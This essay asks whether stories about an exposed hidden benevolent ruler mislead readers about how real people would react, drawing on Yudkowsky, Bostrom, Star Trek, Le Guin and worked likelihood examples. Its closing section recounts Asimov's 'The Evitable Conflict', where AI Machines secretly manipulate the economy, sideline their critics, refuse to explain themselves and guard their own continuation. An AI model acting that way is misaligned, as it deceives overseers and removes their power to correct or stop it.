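# Do Stories Mislead Us About How People React to an Exposed Benevolent Ruler?

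## What a reaction in a story can be evidence for

In an invented novel, a clerk in a prosperous city finds a file proving that the city's computer chose her school, her job and, through a string of arranged accidents, her husband. It has done the same for everyone else, to their benefit. She breaks into the control room and destroys it. The computer is a hidden benevolent ruler, meaning a person, group or machine that manages people for their own good without their knowing that it does so or how far its control extends. Revolt is only one possible reaction. Other citizens might accept the arrangement, keep silent, leave, or ignore the file. A reader may finish the novel more confident that real people would revolt. Whether that inference is sound depends on whether the reader treated the novel as data, as a thought experiment or as a list of possibilities.

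The novel's events are invented, so it is not data in the sense of a record of how somebody behaved. The economist Tyler Cowen, who defends fiction, accepts this in *Is a Novel a Model?* (2005). He denies that novels are data in a social scientist's sense, since they do not narrate true events, but allows that a novel may be "true data" about its creator's mind. A researcher could therefore learn something about the novelist from the clerk's revolt, but could learn about people in general only through the novelist.

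The thought experiment is closer to Cowen's own view of novels, many of which he compares to economists' simulations. An economist chooses values for a model's parameters and works out the result. In a similar way, a novelist starts with a view of human nature, adds particular characters and a particular conflict, and writes down what follows. If readers find the result plausible, that lends some support to the view behind it. Cowen admits that the link is loose. An economist can blame the model when a simulated economy behaves absurdly, but a novel with a sound view of people may be unconvincing because its dialogue is badly written.

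Used this way, the clerk's story supports a conditional claim: someone with her temper, who finds out in this way about this sort of ruler, might well revolt. A reader can also vary one condition at a time, asking whether she would still have broken in if the computer had confessed before she found the file, or if she had been happy with her husband. A reader can't learn from this how many people resemble her.

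A single novel is enough to add a reaction to a list of possibilities. Cowen points out that writers can invent far more stories than history contains, and that some of the reactions in them would not occur to a psychologist planning a study. Wei Dai, a contributor to the reasoning forum LessWrong, calls this benefit fictional insight, which the later post *Learning from counterfactuals* describes as exposure to an idea or hypothesis that the reader had not considered before. If a novelist has the clerk discover the computer and quietly start sending it requests, researchers have one more reaction to look for in real people, even if the novel is bad. But the list doesn't show how likely each reaction is. A reaction's absence from the list is also weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because writers tend to leave out reactions that nobody would pay to read about.

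### The argument against fictional evidence

The problem comes when someone treats an item from the list as data. LessWrong's glossary entry on *generalization from fictional evidence* defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected" for fiction, and traces the phrase to a 2003 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the full argument. Its immediate targets were people who answered any mention of advanced AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but its premises apply beyond AI.

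1. Storytelling and forecasting have different requirements, and even the most diligent science fiction writer is a storyteller first.
2. An author cannot express uncertainty. A forecaster may spread probability over several outcomes, while an author has to pick one line through the future and fill it with detail. (Yudkowsky parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.)
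3. Every detail is a further assumption, yet a short label such as "*The Matrix*" makes the whole bundle look like one idea.
4. On an open question, most of the work lies in finding which possibilities deserve attention. Yudkowsky counts in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds. A scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might need 98 bits before it was worth discussing, and only a handful more to become nearly certain. Anyone who starts from the film has skipped the 98.
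5. Viewers do not believe the film, but they remember it, and they go on to argue as if its events had happened on some other planet much like Earth.

Yudkowsky concludes that an event in a story is never an instance of anything. He once caught himself treating one as if it were. Somebody had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, as though Blumenthal were a real person. He writes that he could properly have said that Vinge chose to depict Blumenthal that way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with Vinge's best forecast. Vinge's choice then gets "an appropriate weight of evidence".

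When a novelist writes about a clerk who revolts, no clerk really revolted, but the novelist's choice to write the revolt is a real event and can be evidence of other things. The question is how much evidence that choice provides.

Yudkowsky's premises don't all apply equally here. He was thinking of the whole future, which could go in a huge number of ways. People can react to an exposed ruler in fewer ways, so an author who must pick one reaction leaves out less. The fourth premise still applies to a lesser degree, because a discussion that opens with "would people revolt or accept?" already leaves out people who say nothing and people who move away. The first premise seems to apply fully.

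One reply to the first premise is that authors observe people. A novelist in 1950 could not study advanced computers but could study the people nearby. The legal scholar Richard Epstein (2002) remarks in *Does Literature Work as Social Science?*, an essay on George Orwell, that the expertise of literary writers often lies in dissecting character. Cowen adds that a successful novelist must make characters live in the reader's mind, which amounts to testing them against the reader's own sense of how people behave. This is a real check on how authors portray people, and nothing comparable constrains their guesses about spaceships.

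The check is only as reliable as readers' knowledge of themselves. Cowen notes that introspection is a poor test where self-deception is common, and that readers tend to like novels that affirm what they already think. Suppose most people believe they would storm the control room, but few actually would. The clerk would still seem realistic to nearly everyone, and the novel would pass the check.

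### Good-story bias

Such a mistaken belief might itself come from stories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this mechanism good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). He supposes that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, because much of what people hear about the future is fiction. He adds that fiction favours scenarios that are fun to watch. Few producers would film the sudden extinction of humanity, without warning and with no successor civilisation, although it may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot invaders. Because familiar scenarios feel more real than unfamiliar ones, he argues, people overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. He recommends giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

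For an exposed ruler, the dramatic hypotheses are an assault on the control room and perhaps a tearful conversion. The boring hypotheses are that most people would complain for two weeks or never finish reading the file. Bostrom's correction favors the boring hypotheses, but he doesn't say by how much. He introduces the bias with "suppose", doesn't measure it, and calls the psychology of risk perception a messy field.

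The correction also applies only to beliefs that came from fiction. Someone who expects revolt because of what happened in real exposures does not need to make it. Besides the pull towards drama, Bostrom remarks in a footnote on an apparent bias towards happy endings, with *Dr. Strangelove* and *On the Beach* as exceptions. In a story about an exposed ruler, a happy ending could be a successful revolt or a contented peace, so a reader can't tell from that bias which way to correct.

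Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, draw a related distinction between intrinsic causes of a change in worry, which bring new evidence, and extrinsic causes, which do not. They conjecture, without audience data, that Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, has raised worry about superintelligence partly as an extrinsic cause. They add that an extrinsic cause can leave people better off, as when a well-made film raises concern about the climate that had been too low. A reader of the clerk's story could likewise come to a correct belief about revolt without a good reason for it.

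### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers of art have argued about the wider question of whether literature gives knowledge of people at all. The best-known attack is Jerome Stolnitz's "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992), which Iris Vidmar analyses and tries to answer in *Literature and Truth* (2019). Stolnitz complains that the truths art offers are banal. Without its characters and setting, he argues, *Pride and Prejudice* shows only that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart. He also complains that art never confirms its truths and easily tolerates contradictions. Vidmar's example is that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind* stand on the same shelf. Sceptics also point out, according to the encyclopedia entry *Art, Truth in*, that critics who extract a thesis from a work do not argue about whether it is true.

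The objection that matters most for exposed rulers is what Vidmar calls the problem of quantification. Stolnitz says we cannot learn from a novel whether a psychological truth in it holds for "all or most or few" real people. On this view, a novel about an exposed ruler cannot show us whether most people would revolt or only a tenth of them.

Those who think literature teaches us about people seldom claim that it shows how common particular reactions are. Vidmar cites Martha Nussbaum in support of the view that literature is a repository of human experience. In Vidmar's summary, Noël Carroll holds that novels clarify moral principles readers already have. Catherine Elgin has written on the connection between literature and understanding. John Gibson's *Between Truth and Triviality* (2003) concedes more to the sceptics, arguing that reading literature may be a thoroughly cognitive experience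 even if literature offers no interesting knowledge.

Vidmar answers the problem of quantification by treating a novel's lesson as a hypothesis. *Madame Bovary* suggests what an unhappily married woman in a position like Emma's might do, but not how many would do it. Vidmar also proposes treating authors as witnesses. Many of them do research, and readers can judge their testimony as they would any informant's, by track record and by fit with experience. She concedes that Stolnitz is right to urge caution, since literature does not meet the standards of reliability that people demand of science.

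Most of the defence does not support treating a story as data about how people would react. Hypotheses only suggest possible reactions, and good thought experiments clarify principles. Testimony comes closest to data, but Vidmar's case for it here rests on realists such as Theodore Dreiser, who wrote about a society they could see. No novelist has met an exposed benevolent computer. A writer can testify at most about children who caught their parents arranging things, or patients who caught their doctors doing the same, and then guess how far the resemblance holds.

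Gregory Currie's doubts are more empirical. In *Book Symposium*, an introduction to his *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), he writes that people often exaggerate how much fiction can teach. Part of his case is about the burden of proof. In a passage quoted in Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's 2020 review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie observes that philosophers who accuse fiction of doing harm have generally looked for evidence, while some writers have praised its power to improve us in whole books without even considering providing any. According to a library summary of *Imagining and Knowing*, he is also wary of optimism about authors' psychological insight. Brian Boyd replies in *Learning from Fiction?* that Currie underrates imagination and holds fiction to a standard that science does not meet, since science aims at bold discoveries that later ones may displace. That seems fair as an account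 of where ideas come from, but it does not help anyone who wants to know how many people would revolt.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Even if authors know something about people and also write revolts for other reasons, we can still work out how strongly a revolt in a story supports a claim about how real people react. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the revolt if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Every number below is invented.

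Consider the claim that most people would revolt on learning of a hidden benevolent ruler. Suppose 80% of stories on the theme would show a revolt if the claim were true. Suppose 70% still would if it were false, because a revolt gives the writer a conflict and a climax whatever the writer believes about people. A reader starts undecided, at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

The reader now finishes one story, and it ends in revolt. The likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reader's even odds by that ratio gives odds of 8 to 7, which raises the reader's probability from 50% to about 53%.

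If ten authors independently decide to write a revolt, their stories multiply the odds by 1.14 ten times, for a total factor of about 3.8, which brings the reader's belief to about 79%. If nine of them instead wrote revolts because the first one sold, they would have done so whatever people are like, so each of the nine has a ratio of 1 and the reader's belief stays at 53%. In a milder version, each later author follows the first nine times in ten and otherwise decides alone. The probability of each further revolt is then 98% if the claim is true and 97% if it is false, and all ten together bring the reader's belief to only 56%.

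A story in which people accept the ruler is stronger evidence than one in which they revolt. Acceptance stories make up 20% of the total if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, so the ratio is two thirds and belief in the claim falls from 50% to 40%. That is a change of ten percentage points, compared with three for a revolt. The change is larger because a writer who shows acceptance gives up an easy climax, and writers do that more often if people would in fact accept. It takes about three independent revolts to cancel one acceptance.

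| What the undecided reader has read | Likelihood ratio | Belief that most people would revolt |
|---|---|---|
| One revolt | 1.14 | 53% |
| Ten independent revolts | 3.80 | 79% |
| Ten revolts, the later nine mostly copies | 1.25 | 56% |
| One acceptance | 0.67 | 40% |
| Eight revolts and two acceptances, all independent | 1.29 | 56% |
| Seven revolts and three acceptances, all independent | 0.75 | 43% |

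The last row is probably the least intuitive, because seven revolts in ten stories count slightly against the claim when they look like strong support for it. On these numbers, the genre would produce seven in ten if most people would not revolt. Generalizing from fictional evidence is the mistake of comparing the share of stories with a revolt to zero instead of to seventy per cent.

An ordinary shelf of stories also provides little evidence for distinguishing similar rates of revolt. A reader would typically need more than a hundred independent stories to tell, with 95% confidence, whether they came from a world that yields revolts 80% of the time or one that yields them 70% of the time.

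### Where the example breaks

The ten-point gap between 80 and 70 represents how much authors' knowledge of people shapes their endings. Nobody has measured it. Vidmar's arguments support a wider gap, and Currie's support a narrower one. If the two rates were equal, no number of stories should change a careful reader's mind about how people react.

A second difficulty is that an acceptance gets extra weight on the assumption that its author gave up the easy climax to show something true about people. An author who is convinced that wise managers deserve obedience, and writes the story to prove it, might write an acceptance 95% of the time whatever real people would do. The ratio is then 1, and the undecided reader should stay at 50%.

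In Yudkowsky's parable *The Bottom Line*, the owners of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, compete to hire a clever advertiser. The advertiser writes the conclusion before finding arguments for it, so the conclusion may be evidence about the owners' finances but not about which box holds the diamond. If a curious person lists the signs on both boxes before writing "85%", that number is evidence about the diamond. A reaction in a story should likewise be discounted if the author's views settled it in advance. Isaac Asimov is an obvious author to check because he brought settled views about robots to his fiction. The discount applies equally to a revolt written by someone who is sure that no free person would tolerate a master.

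A story written from conviction can still be some evidence of how people react, because the author's conviction may come from experience. If a writer came to believe that people would accept the ruler after watching people accept other things, that belief is itself weak evidence. Its strength depends on how much more common the belief would be if people did tend to accept such things than if they didn't.

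Famous stories raise a harder problem, because the ten examples a reader thinks of are not a random sample of everything written. Publishers bought them, audiences remembered them, and the reader picked them. Cowen observes that no one can read more than a small fraction of published novels and that people lean towards novels that fit their ideology, so a left-wing reader may prefer Upton Sinclair and a libertarian Ayn Rand.

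Suppose a revolt is three times as likely as an acceptance to become famous. Then revolts make up 92% of famous stories if the claim is true and about 88% if it is false, so one famous revolt raises the undecided reader's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 51%. One famous acceptance would lower it from 50% to 38%.

That result holds only if fame depends on the ending alone. An acceptance may become famous because it shocks readers, and it shocks them most where most people would revolt. Suppose that if most people would revolt, an acceptance is twice as likely as a revolt to become famous, and that otherwise the two are equally likely to. Acceptances are then a third of the famous stories if most people would revolt and 30% if they would not, so a famous acceptance *raises* the belief that people would revolt, to about 53%. Discounting every famous story equally therefore cannot correct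 the sample, because the direction of the correction depends on why each story became famous. A researcher could avoid the problem by counting every story on the theme in a fixed run of magazines, remembered or not, though many of the forgotten ones may well be copies.

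## How the need for conflict shapes the reaction

The worked example assumed that 70% of stories about an exposed ruler would show a revolt even if most real people would not revolt. Much of that figure represents story needs, meaning demands on a text that do not come from the author's beliefs about people. The most obvious is the need for conflict, which affects who reacts in the story, what they react to and how much of the reaction the reader sees.

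### From a contented city to a smashed control room

A benevolent ruler who succeeds gives a novelist little to write about. The clerk's city is prosperous, and her husband suits her. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", a Christmas essay published in the weekly *Tribune* in 1943 under the pseudonym John Freeman, George Orwell argued that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because for once they have enough to eat. People in favourable utopias have enough every day, and Orwell found them dreary, from the reasonable horses of *Gulliver's Travels* to the citizens of H. G. Wells's hygienic garden suburbs. He thought Heaven was as great a flop as Utopia, though writers had often described Hell convincingly.

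Orwell's evidence is his own reading, and he also suggests another explanation for fictional revolts. He claimed that real people had become politically motivated to avoid a world like Wells's, and that one source of fascism was the desire to escape a world that was too rational and too comfortable. If he was right, a novelist whose citizens rebel against comfort may be describing something true about people, in which case the need for conflict explains only part of the revolt. He did not say how many people felt this way.

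Even when a writer just wants a plot, the exposure is often the only struggle left, because the ruler has removed the ordinary troubles. The writer can send invaders or build the tension from a puzzle, as Isaac Asimov did in "The Evitable Conflict". But a writer who invents a secret ruler will usually want to use the secret in the plot.

Once the ruler is exposed, someone has to object, or the story has no conflict. But the writer needs only one objector and can choose from the whole population. If one citizen in a thousand would revolt, a city of a million contains a thousand rebels, and the novel is about one of them. So a story of revolt can be believable even if 99.9% of citizens would not revolt.

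The objection also has to escalate. If the clerk wrote a letter of complaint and the computer apologised and let her choose her next job, the book would be over by chapter four. To keep the story going, the writer has the computer refuse, then delete the file, then have her followed. Each step makes the ruler less benevolent. By the time the clerk breaks down the door, she is fighting a ruler that persecutes her, so her revolt is poor evidence of how she would treat one that had only ever been kind.

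Finally, the writer has to resolve the conflict by the end of the story. This favours a ruler that the hero can defeat in one scene, such as a machine in a single room. A ministry with forty thousand employees could manage people just as secretly, but nobody could switch it off. Stories also tend to end before anyone has to work out who will run essential services such as the water supply.

### "The Return of the Archons"

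The *Star Trek* episode "The Return of the Archons", which NBC broadcast on 9 February 1967, goes through all these steps in fifty minutes. The starship *Enterprise* visits the planet Beta III, where placid townspeople call themselves "of the Body" and obey a ruler, Landru, whom they never meet in person. Six thousand years earlier, Landru had rescued their ancestors from war and anarchy. He died long ago, and a computer he programmed has governed ever since, controlling the inhabitants' minds. The planet is peaceful except during "Festival", a night of violence that the visitors run into soon after they arrive.

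Captain Kirk and his first officer, Spock, end Landru's rule, though they have only just landed and owe the ruler nothing. Some inhabitants object to the ruler, and an underground helps the visitors, but another local reports them to the robed enforcers. The computer then takes over the mind of the ship's doctor, and heat beams from the planet will bring down the *Enterprise* within twelve hours. Kirk has to stop the machine to save his crew, and he would have had to even if everyone on Beta III had known about it and adored it.

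The episode contains the series' first reference to the Prime Directive, which forbids the crew to interfere with other cultures. Obeying it would have ended the story early, but Kirk decides that it protects only cultures that are living and growing. He and Spock then blast through a wall, find the computer and persuade it that it has harmed the people by destroying their creativity. It destroys itself, and Kirk leaves advisers behind to help reform the society.

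Apart from the underground, the townspeople lose their ruler before they learn what it was and choose what to do about it. The episode therefore contains very little evidence about how managed people react when their ruler is exposed, and mostly shows how armed visitors react when a computer attacks them.

Eight months later the same director, Joseph Pevney, made "The Apple", in which the crew finds people who live only to serve a machine, and again destroys the machine. The plot later became something of a cliché. As the worked example shows, a second episode from the same series adds hardly any evidence to the first, because the two are not independent.

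### Measurements of plots and villains

One television episode can illustrate the mechanism, but it isn't enough to show that stories in general build towards a struggle and then settle it. The largest study of its kind is *The narrative arc* (2020), by the psychologists Ryan Boyd, Blackburn and Pennebaker. They used a computer to count words in about 40,000 traditional narratives, such as novels and film scripts, and about 20,000 other texts: newspaper science reporting, TED talks and US Supreme Court opinions.

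The traditional narratives showed three processes. Staging, or setting the scene, shows up in articles and prepositions, which are most common at the start. Plot progression shows up in pronouns and auxiliary verbs and, according to the review article *Stories in Action*, peaks at the end. Cognitive tension starts low and peaks in the middle. It shows up in words such as "think" and "because", which Blackburn gives as examples in Lancaster University's *Authors' 'Invisible' Words Reveal Blueprint for Storytelling*. The fact-driven texts followed different patterns. In TED talks, for instance, tension words become steadily more common through to the end.

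This fits a story in which trouble builds and someone deals with it, but it is weak support for the idea that conflict produces revolts. The tension words show characters or narrators thinking things through. A clerk who agonises over whether to forgive the computer would produce them as readily as one who plans to destroy it. *Songs tell a story* applied the same word categories to lyrics and found tension that starts relatively high and falls steadily. The word counts cannot identify an opponent, a ruler or a rebellion, and they are not specific to science fiction.

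Boyd and colleagues also found no evidence that stories closer to the normal shape were more popular. That counts against the simplest version of the mechanism, in which writers supply a standard rise and fall because audiences reward it. Popularity may depend on something narrower, such as narrative reversals. PsyPost's *This simple narrative element can predict a story's popularity, study finds* reports a study that links them to success. But a character who learns that a computer chose her husband has already had a reversal, whether or not she then rebels. A taste for reversals would therefore explain why writers like exposures, but not why they like revolts.

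Films are similarly regular. In *Narrative theory and the dynamics of popular movies*, Cutting (2016) used 12 studies of features such as shot length, music and action shots to argue that popular films consist of a setup, complication, development and climax. A film about an exposed ruler would therefore have a climax near the end. A battle fits there easily, but so does a scene in which the hero gives in.

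Memory may push in the same direction. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* argues that people remember stories better when they match a familiar pattern, and alter those that don't. If people barely reacted to an exposure, later retellings might give the story a more familiar ending. The paper offers this as an account of how familiar patterns persist, but leaves open why these particular patterns became familiar.

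Other research concerns who plays the villain. For *Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels*, Johnson, Carroll and colleagues (2011) used a web survey to ask 519 scholars and students of nineteenth-century British literature about 435 characters from 143 canonical Victorian novels. Respondents rated the characters' goals, success in reaching them, choice of mates and personality on the standard five-factor model. The novels largely matched what modern psychologists know about personality, except that the novelists gave extra weight to agreeableness, or being warm and cooperative.

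This modestly supports the view that novelists observe people well, though there is also a measured, systematic gap between people in stories and real people. In a later article from the same project, Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2012) concluded that protagonists and their friends form cooperative communities, while antagonists show dominance that threatens the community.

A hidden benevolent ruler does not fit this pattern neatly, because the ruler cares for others like a protagonist and controls them like an antagonist. A writer who follows the Victorian convention can resolve this by revealing that the kindness was false or by letting the heroes overthrow the ruler anyway. Either choice would put a revolt in the story, even if the writer did not believe that real people would revolt.

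But the finding is that antagonists tend to be domineering, while the argument needs domineering characters to tend to be antagonists. Even if most antagonists are domineering, most domineering characters could be fathers, employers and guardians whom nobody overthrows. The raters also knew the books, so they may have scored characters as more domineering because they remembered them as villains. And canonical Victorian novels differ greatly from magazine science fiction. Dickens's *Great Expectations* even offers a counterexample close to the theme. Pip learns that the secret benefactor who made him a gentleman is a convict, Magwitch. He recoils and refuses to take any more of the money, but he tries to smuggle Magwitch out of the country and sits with him until he dies. His reaction is neither revolt nor simple acceptance, and Dickens had a whole novel in which to develop it.

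### When writers did without conflict

If the need for conflict produces the extreme reactions, they should become rarer where writers give up conflict or authorities forbid it. The Soviet Union came close to trying this. In the late 1940s, literary ideologues, including the playwright Nikolai Virta, reasoned that Soviet society had eliminated almost all its defects, so literature could no longer show a conflict between good and bad, but at most one between good and better. This official doctrine rested on the same problem novelists face with a contented city, where the ruler has succeeded and there is nothing left to fight about.

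Contemporary Soviet plays were feeble. In *Ferment of Ideas in Russia*, the historian Isaac Deutscher (1954) reported that the public, critics, actors and producers had grumbled about the lack of real conflict even while Stalin was alive. By 1954, he wrote, audiences were booing and hissing. He also compared classical and contemporary plays on the same stage, which is useful because the theatre stays constant. A classical play was usually a "sublime artistic festival", while a contemporary play turned the stage into a "pit of boredom".

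The Soviet leadership began the retreat from the doctrine. In *Sovjetrysk litteraturpolitik*, a Swedish account of Soviet literary policy, Anton Karlgren argues that the supposed writers' revolt after Stalin's death in 1953 is a myth. In his view, foreign observers mistook the writers' delayed response to an order from Stalin for rebellion. Stalin had sent the order through an editorial in *Pravda* in April 1952. That autumn Neuer Weg (1952), the East German ruling party's journal, described a passionate discussion in the Soviet press about the need to portray conflicts, and urged East German artists to study it. It explained that such conflicts now arose from the development of Soviet society and from communist morality, and no longer from irreconcilable class antagonisms.

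The episode suggests that audiences miss conflict when it is gone, but the evidence is weak. Playwrights had to leave out conflict and also flatter a society whose faults the audience knew well, so either could have caused the booing. Classical plays also had an advantage because the dull ones had been dropped long ago. The doctrine left writers no room for ordinary reactions either. A conflictless play about an exposed ruler could hardly have shown citizens grumbling or asking for changes, and would have had to show them grateful, which is also an extreme reaction.

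A voluntary refusal is more informative. The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin rejected the assumption that a story is a conflict, and in 1989 *Harper's* published a piece by her titled *Writing without conflict*. According to a description on the book site LiveLib, she wrote in her manual *Steering the Craft* that "story is change". Conflict may cause the change, but so may relating, finding, losing, bearing, discovering or parting.

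Le Guin's list comes close to describing an exposure. Discovering is the exposure itself, bearing is one way of accepting it, and parting is leaving. On her view, a writer could tell the whole story of an exposed ruler without a fight. This shows that the need for conflict is a habit writers can drop. It doesn't show how many do, and her view "veers sharply from the mainstream" of writing manuals, according to the description.

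Advocates of the East Asian form called kishōtenketsu go further. downes.ca's *The significance of plot without conflict* claims that Chinese and Japanese writers have for centuries used a plot with no built-in conflict, and attributes the Western belief that plots need conflict to insularity. Oh (2025), in *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing*, more carefully says that conflict may be present but does not drive the story. The form is named after its four parts: introduction (*ki*), development (*shō*), a turn (*ten*) and conclusion (*ketsu*). The turn changes how the reader sees everything before it, and the protagonist can be passive throughout.

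Oh's main example happens to be a story about an exposed benevolent ruler. In Eto Mori's novel *Colorful*, the narrator is a dead soul whom God orders back to earth in the body of Makoto, a boy who has killed himself. He must discover the mistake he made in his former life. An angel guides him, but he takes little interest in the task. At the turn he realises that he is Makoto, and that heaven arranged this to let him see his life from outside. He complains to the angel: "You tricked me. You even forced me to work." Then he accepts what has happened, is glad to be alive and goes back to his family.

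No one rebels against heaven, and the acceptance isn't sinister either. The narrator protests for a moment, sees that the trick did him good and gets on with his life. This may be closer to how people behave than anything on Beta III. But it is only one novel, and Mori wrote it to lighten the hearts of young people who were tired of living, an aim that would have ruled out a bitter ending in any narrative form. This form also still calls for a revelation, so writers have as much reason as ever to include an exposure, even though they don't need a fight afterwards.

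Kishōtenketsu does not reliably show how East Asian writers see people. Oh cites the linguist Ryuko Kubota, who objects that contrasts between Eastern and Western writing rest on a small selection of works and treat cultures as fixed, and who notes that native English speakers have used the pattern in essays. Oh also cites David Cahill, who observes that the Chinese word for the turn can mean almost any kind of shift. *The Moon Is Beautiful Tonight*, an essay in The Millions by a writer whose workshop friends often said her stories lacked conflict, contrasts East and West "at the risk of generalization". Nobody seems to have counted how exposures end in kishōtenketsu stories and compared the results with Western stories.

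### Acceptance as horror

Revolt is not the only reaction that can supply a conflict. Even if every character accepts the ruler, the reader can object. Le Guin's own story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) works this way. Omelas is a joyful city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. The child sits in filth in a locked basement room, and if anyone comforted or freed it, the city's prosperity would end that day. Adults explain this to children when they are about eight to twelve. Many of the children go home in tears or in a rage and brood over it, some for years. Most then come to terms with it, reasoning that the locked-up child is by now too damaged to gain much from freedom. Nobody frees the child, though a few people walk out of the city alone and do not come back.

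Omelas only loosely matches the case of a hidden benevolent ruler. It has no king, and the citizens themselves keep up the arrangement and hide it only from the very young. Even so, the story includes an exposure and two reactions to it. Most people accept what they learn, and a few leave. Le Guin also addresses Orwell's complaint. Her narrator struggles to make the happy city believable, asks whether the reader accepts it and, expecting a no, brings in the suffering child. The narrator then asks whether the people aren't more credible now. The child's suffering provides the contrast that Orwell thought a picture of happiness needed.

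A story in which people accept the ruler is weaker evidence when the acceptance is horrifying, because the author has given up less drama. In the worked example, one story of acceptance shifted the reader's estimate more than one revolt did because its author had given up an easy climax. If "most people stay" is as disturbing to read as "the hero smashes the machine" is exciting, a writer has a reason to choose it whatever real people would do, and the likelihood ratio moves back towards 1. Only undramatic acceptances, such as the one in *Colorful*, deserve the extra weight, and only if the author did not settle the ending in advance for another reason.

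### The reactions that drop out

Reactions that fall between revolt and horrifying acceptance give a writer little to work with. The clerk might bargain, offering to keep the job and the husband if the computer asks her before it arranges anything else. Or she might lose interest. Bargaining takes many scenes and tends to end in a compromise that both sides later reopen, while boredom and indifference barely fill one scene. Real people sometimes prefer not to know at all, and then a novelist has no exposure to write about. Writers who do include such reactions often summarize them, as Le Guin does when she covers years of brooding in a paragraph.

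Leaving out the people in the middle misleads readers more than simply favouring stories of revolt would, as an example with two invented cities shows. Suppose that writers never tell stories about these people, and that a revolt is twice as likely as an acceptance to become a story.

| Reaction to the exposure, per 100 people | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | 10 | 40 |
| Accept wholeheartedly | 15 | 60 |
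| Bargain, lose interest or ignore it | 75 | 0 |
| Revolts for every three acceptances in the stories | 4 | 4 |

In the first city, the ten rebels count double, which gives 20 stories of revolt to 15 of acceptance. In the second, the figures are 80 and 60. Both ratios are four to three, so a reader with every story from both cities could not tell the cities apart, even though three quarters of the people in the first did nothing a writer would use. A reader who knew that writers preferred revolts by two to one could correct for that and recover the true ratio of revolt to acceptance, but not the size of the middle group, because there are no stories about that group to count.

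## How an author's convictions decide between revolt and acceptance

A writer who leaves out the people in the middle still has to choose between revolt and acceptance. Either reaction can supply the conflict a story needs, so the choice often depends on what the writer already believes about machines, rulers or freedom. Isaac Asimov, B. F. Skinner, Jack Williamson and Arthur C. Clarke each published a story about benevolent management between 1947 and 1953. The first three left accounts of their beliefs, and Clarke's book carried a notice about what he did not believe.

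### Asimov and the safe machine

Asimov says he began writing about robots because he was tired of stories in which they were a menace. In his 1982 introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he recalls that as a teenager he sorted robot stories into two classes. Robot-as-Pathos stories, about lovable machines and cruel humans, charmed him, but Robot-as-Menace stories "palled dreadfully". In another introduction, quoted on a University of Michigan page, he complains that the menace stories all had the same plot, in which people build robots and the robots destroy them. As someone interested in science, he resented the suggestion that knowledge ends in ruin.

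On 10 June 1939, Isaac Asimov sat down to write a pathos story about a robot nurse, but began to imagine robots as industrial products that matter-of-fact engineers designed for particular jobs and fitted with safety features. An Aberystwyth University page on technophobia quotes his later argument that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, so the makers of robots would also think about danger. His fictional safeguards became the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. He called the unreasoning fear of robots the "Frankenstein complex".

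Asimov went further in a 1976 talk that Ingersoll (1987) published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*. He said that machines intelligent enough to replace people should do so, since *Homo sapiens* had no divine right to the top position. An author who thinks this has little reason to write a hero who destroys the computer.

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place in 2052. Everyone knows that four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the economy. People follow their directions because the results are good, and war, unemployment and famine have ended. But nobody knows how far the Machines' control extends, so they are still a hidden benevolent ruler.

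Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand tons, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden are short of their target, and a food plant at Tientsin is laying men off. Byerley fears these are the first steps towards a war. The director of research assures him that the Machines cannot make mistakes, but adds that no human could check, because earlier machines did the calculations for later ones through ten successive steps. Byerley has a Machine asked directly, and it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation".

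He then discovers that several people connected with the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who hate taking orders from a machine. He concludes that they are disobeying the Machines on purpose to discredit them. He proposes to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible posts, although he admits that this means giving up some civil liberties.

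Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that he has it backwards. The Machines expect some disobedience and adjust their answers for it, so the errors must be deliberate. They have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity as a whole, and they reason that nothing would harm humanity more than losing them. They are therefore easing their opponents out of positions of influence. A member named Vrasayana lost his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor after the Machine failed to warn him to modernise, and he now works in the competitor's plant with less responsibility and lower pay. The man who delayed the canal has lost his post, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry.

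Calvin also explains the secrecy. The truth might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, and the Machines must not make people unhappy. She adds that the best future for humanity might be a world of small farms, or a caste system, or anarchy. The Machines would take people there without telling them, because people think whatever they are used to is good and would fight the change. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had any, since it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. He calls this horrible. The story ends with her reply that it may be wonderful, because all conflicts are now avoidable.

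Asimov made acceptance the reasonable response, because the Machines do little harm, the alternative is war, and Calvin, who knows more about robots than anyone, vouches for them. He also made resistance useless. Calvin warns Byerley that the Machines would block any move he made against their opponents, and says that no one can stop them, so Byerley can be horrified but can't do anything about it.

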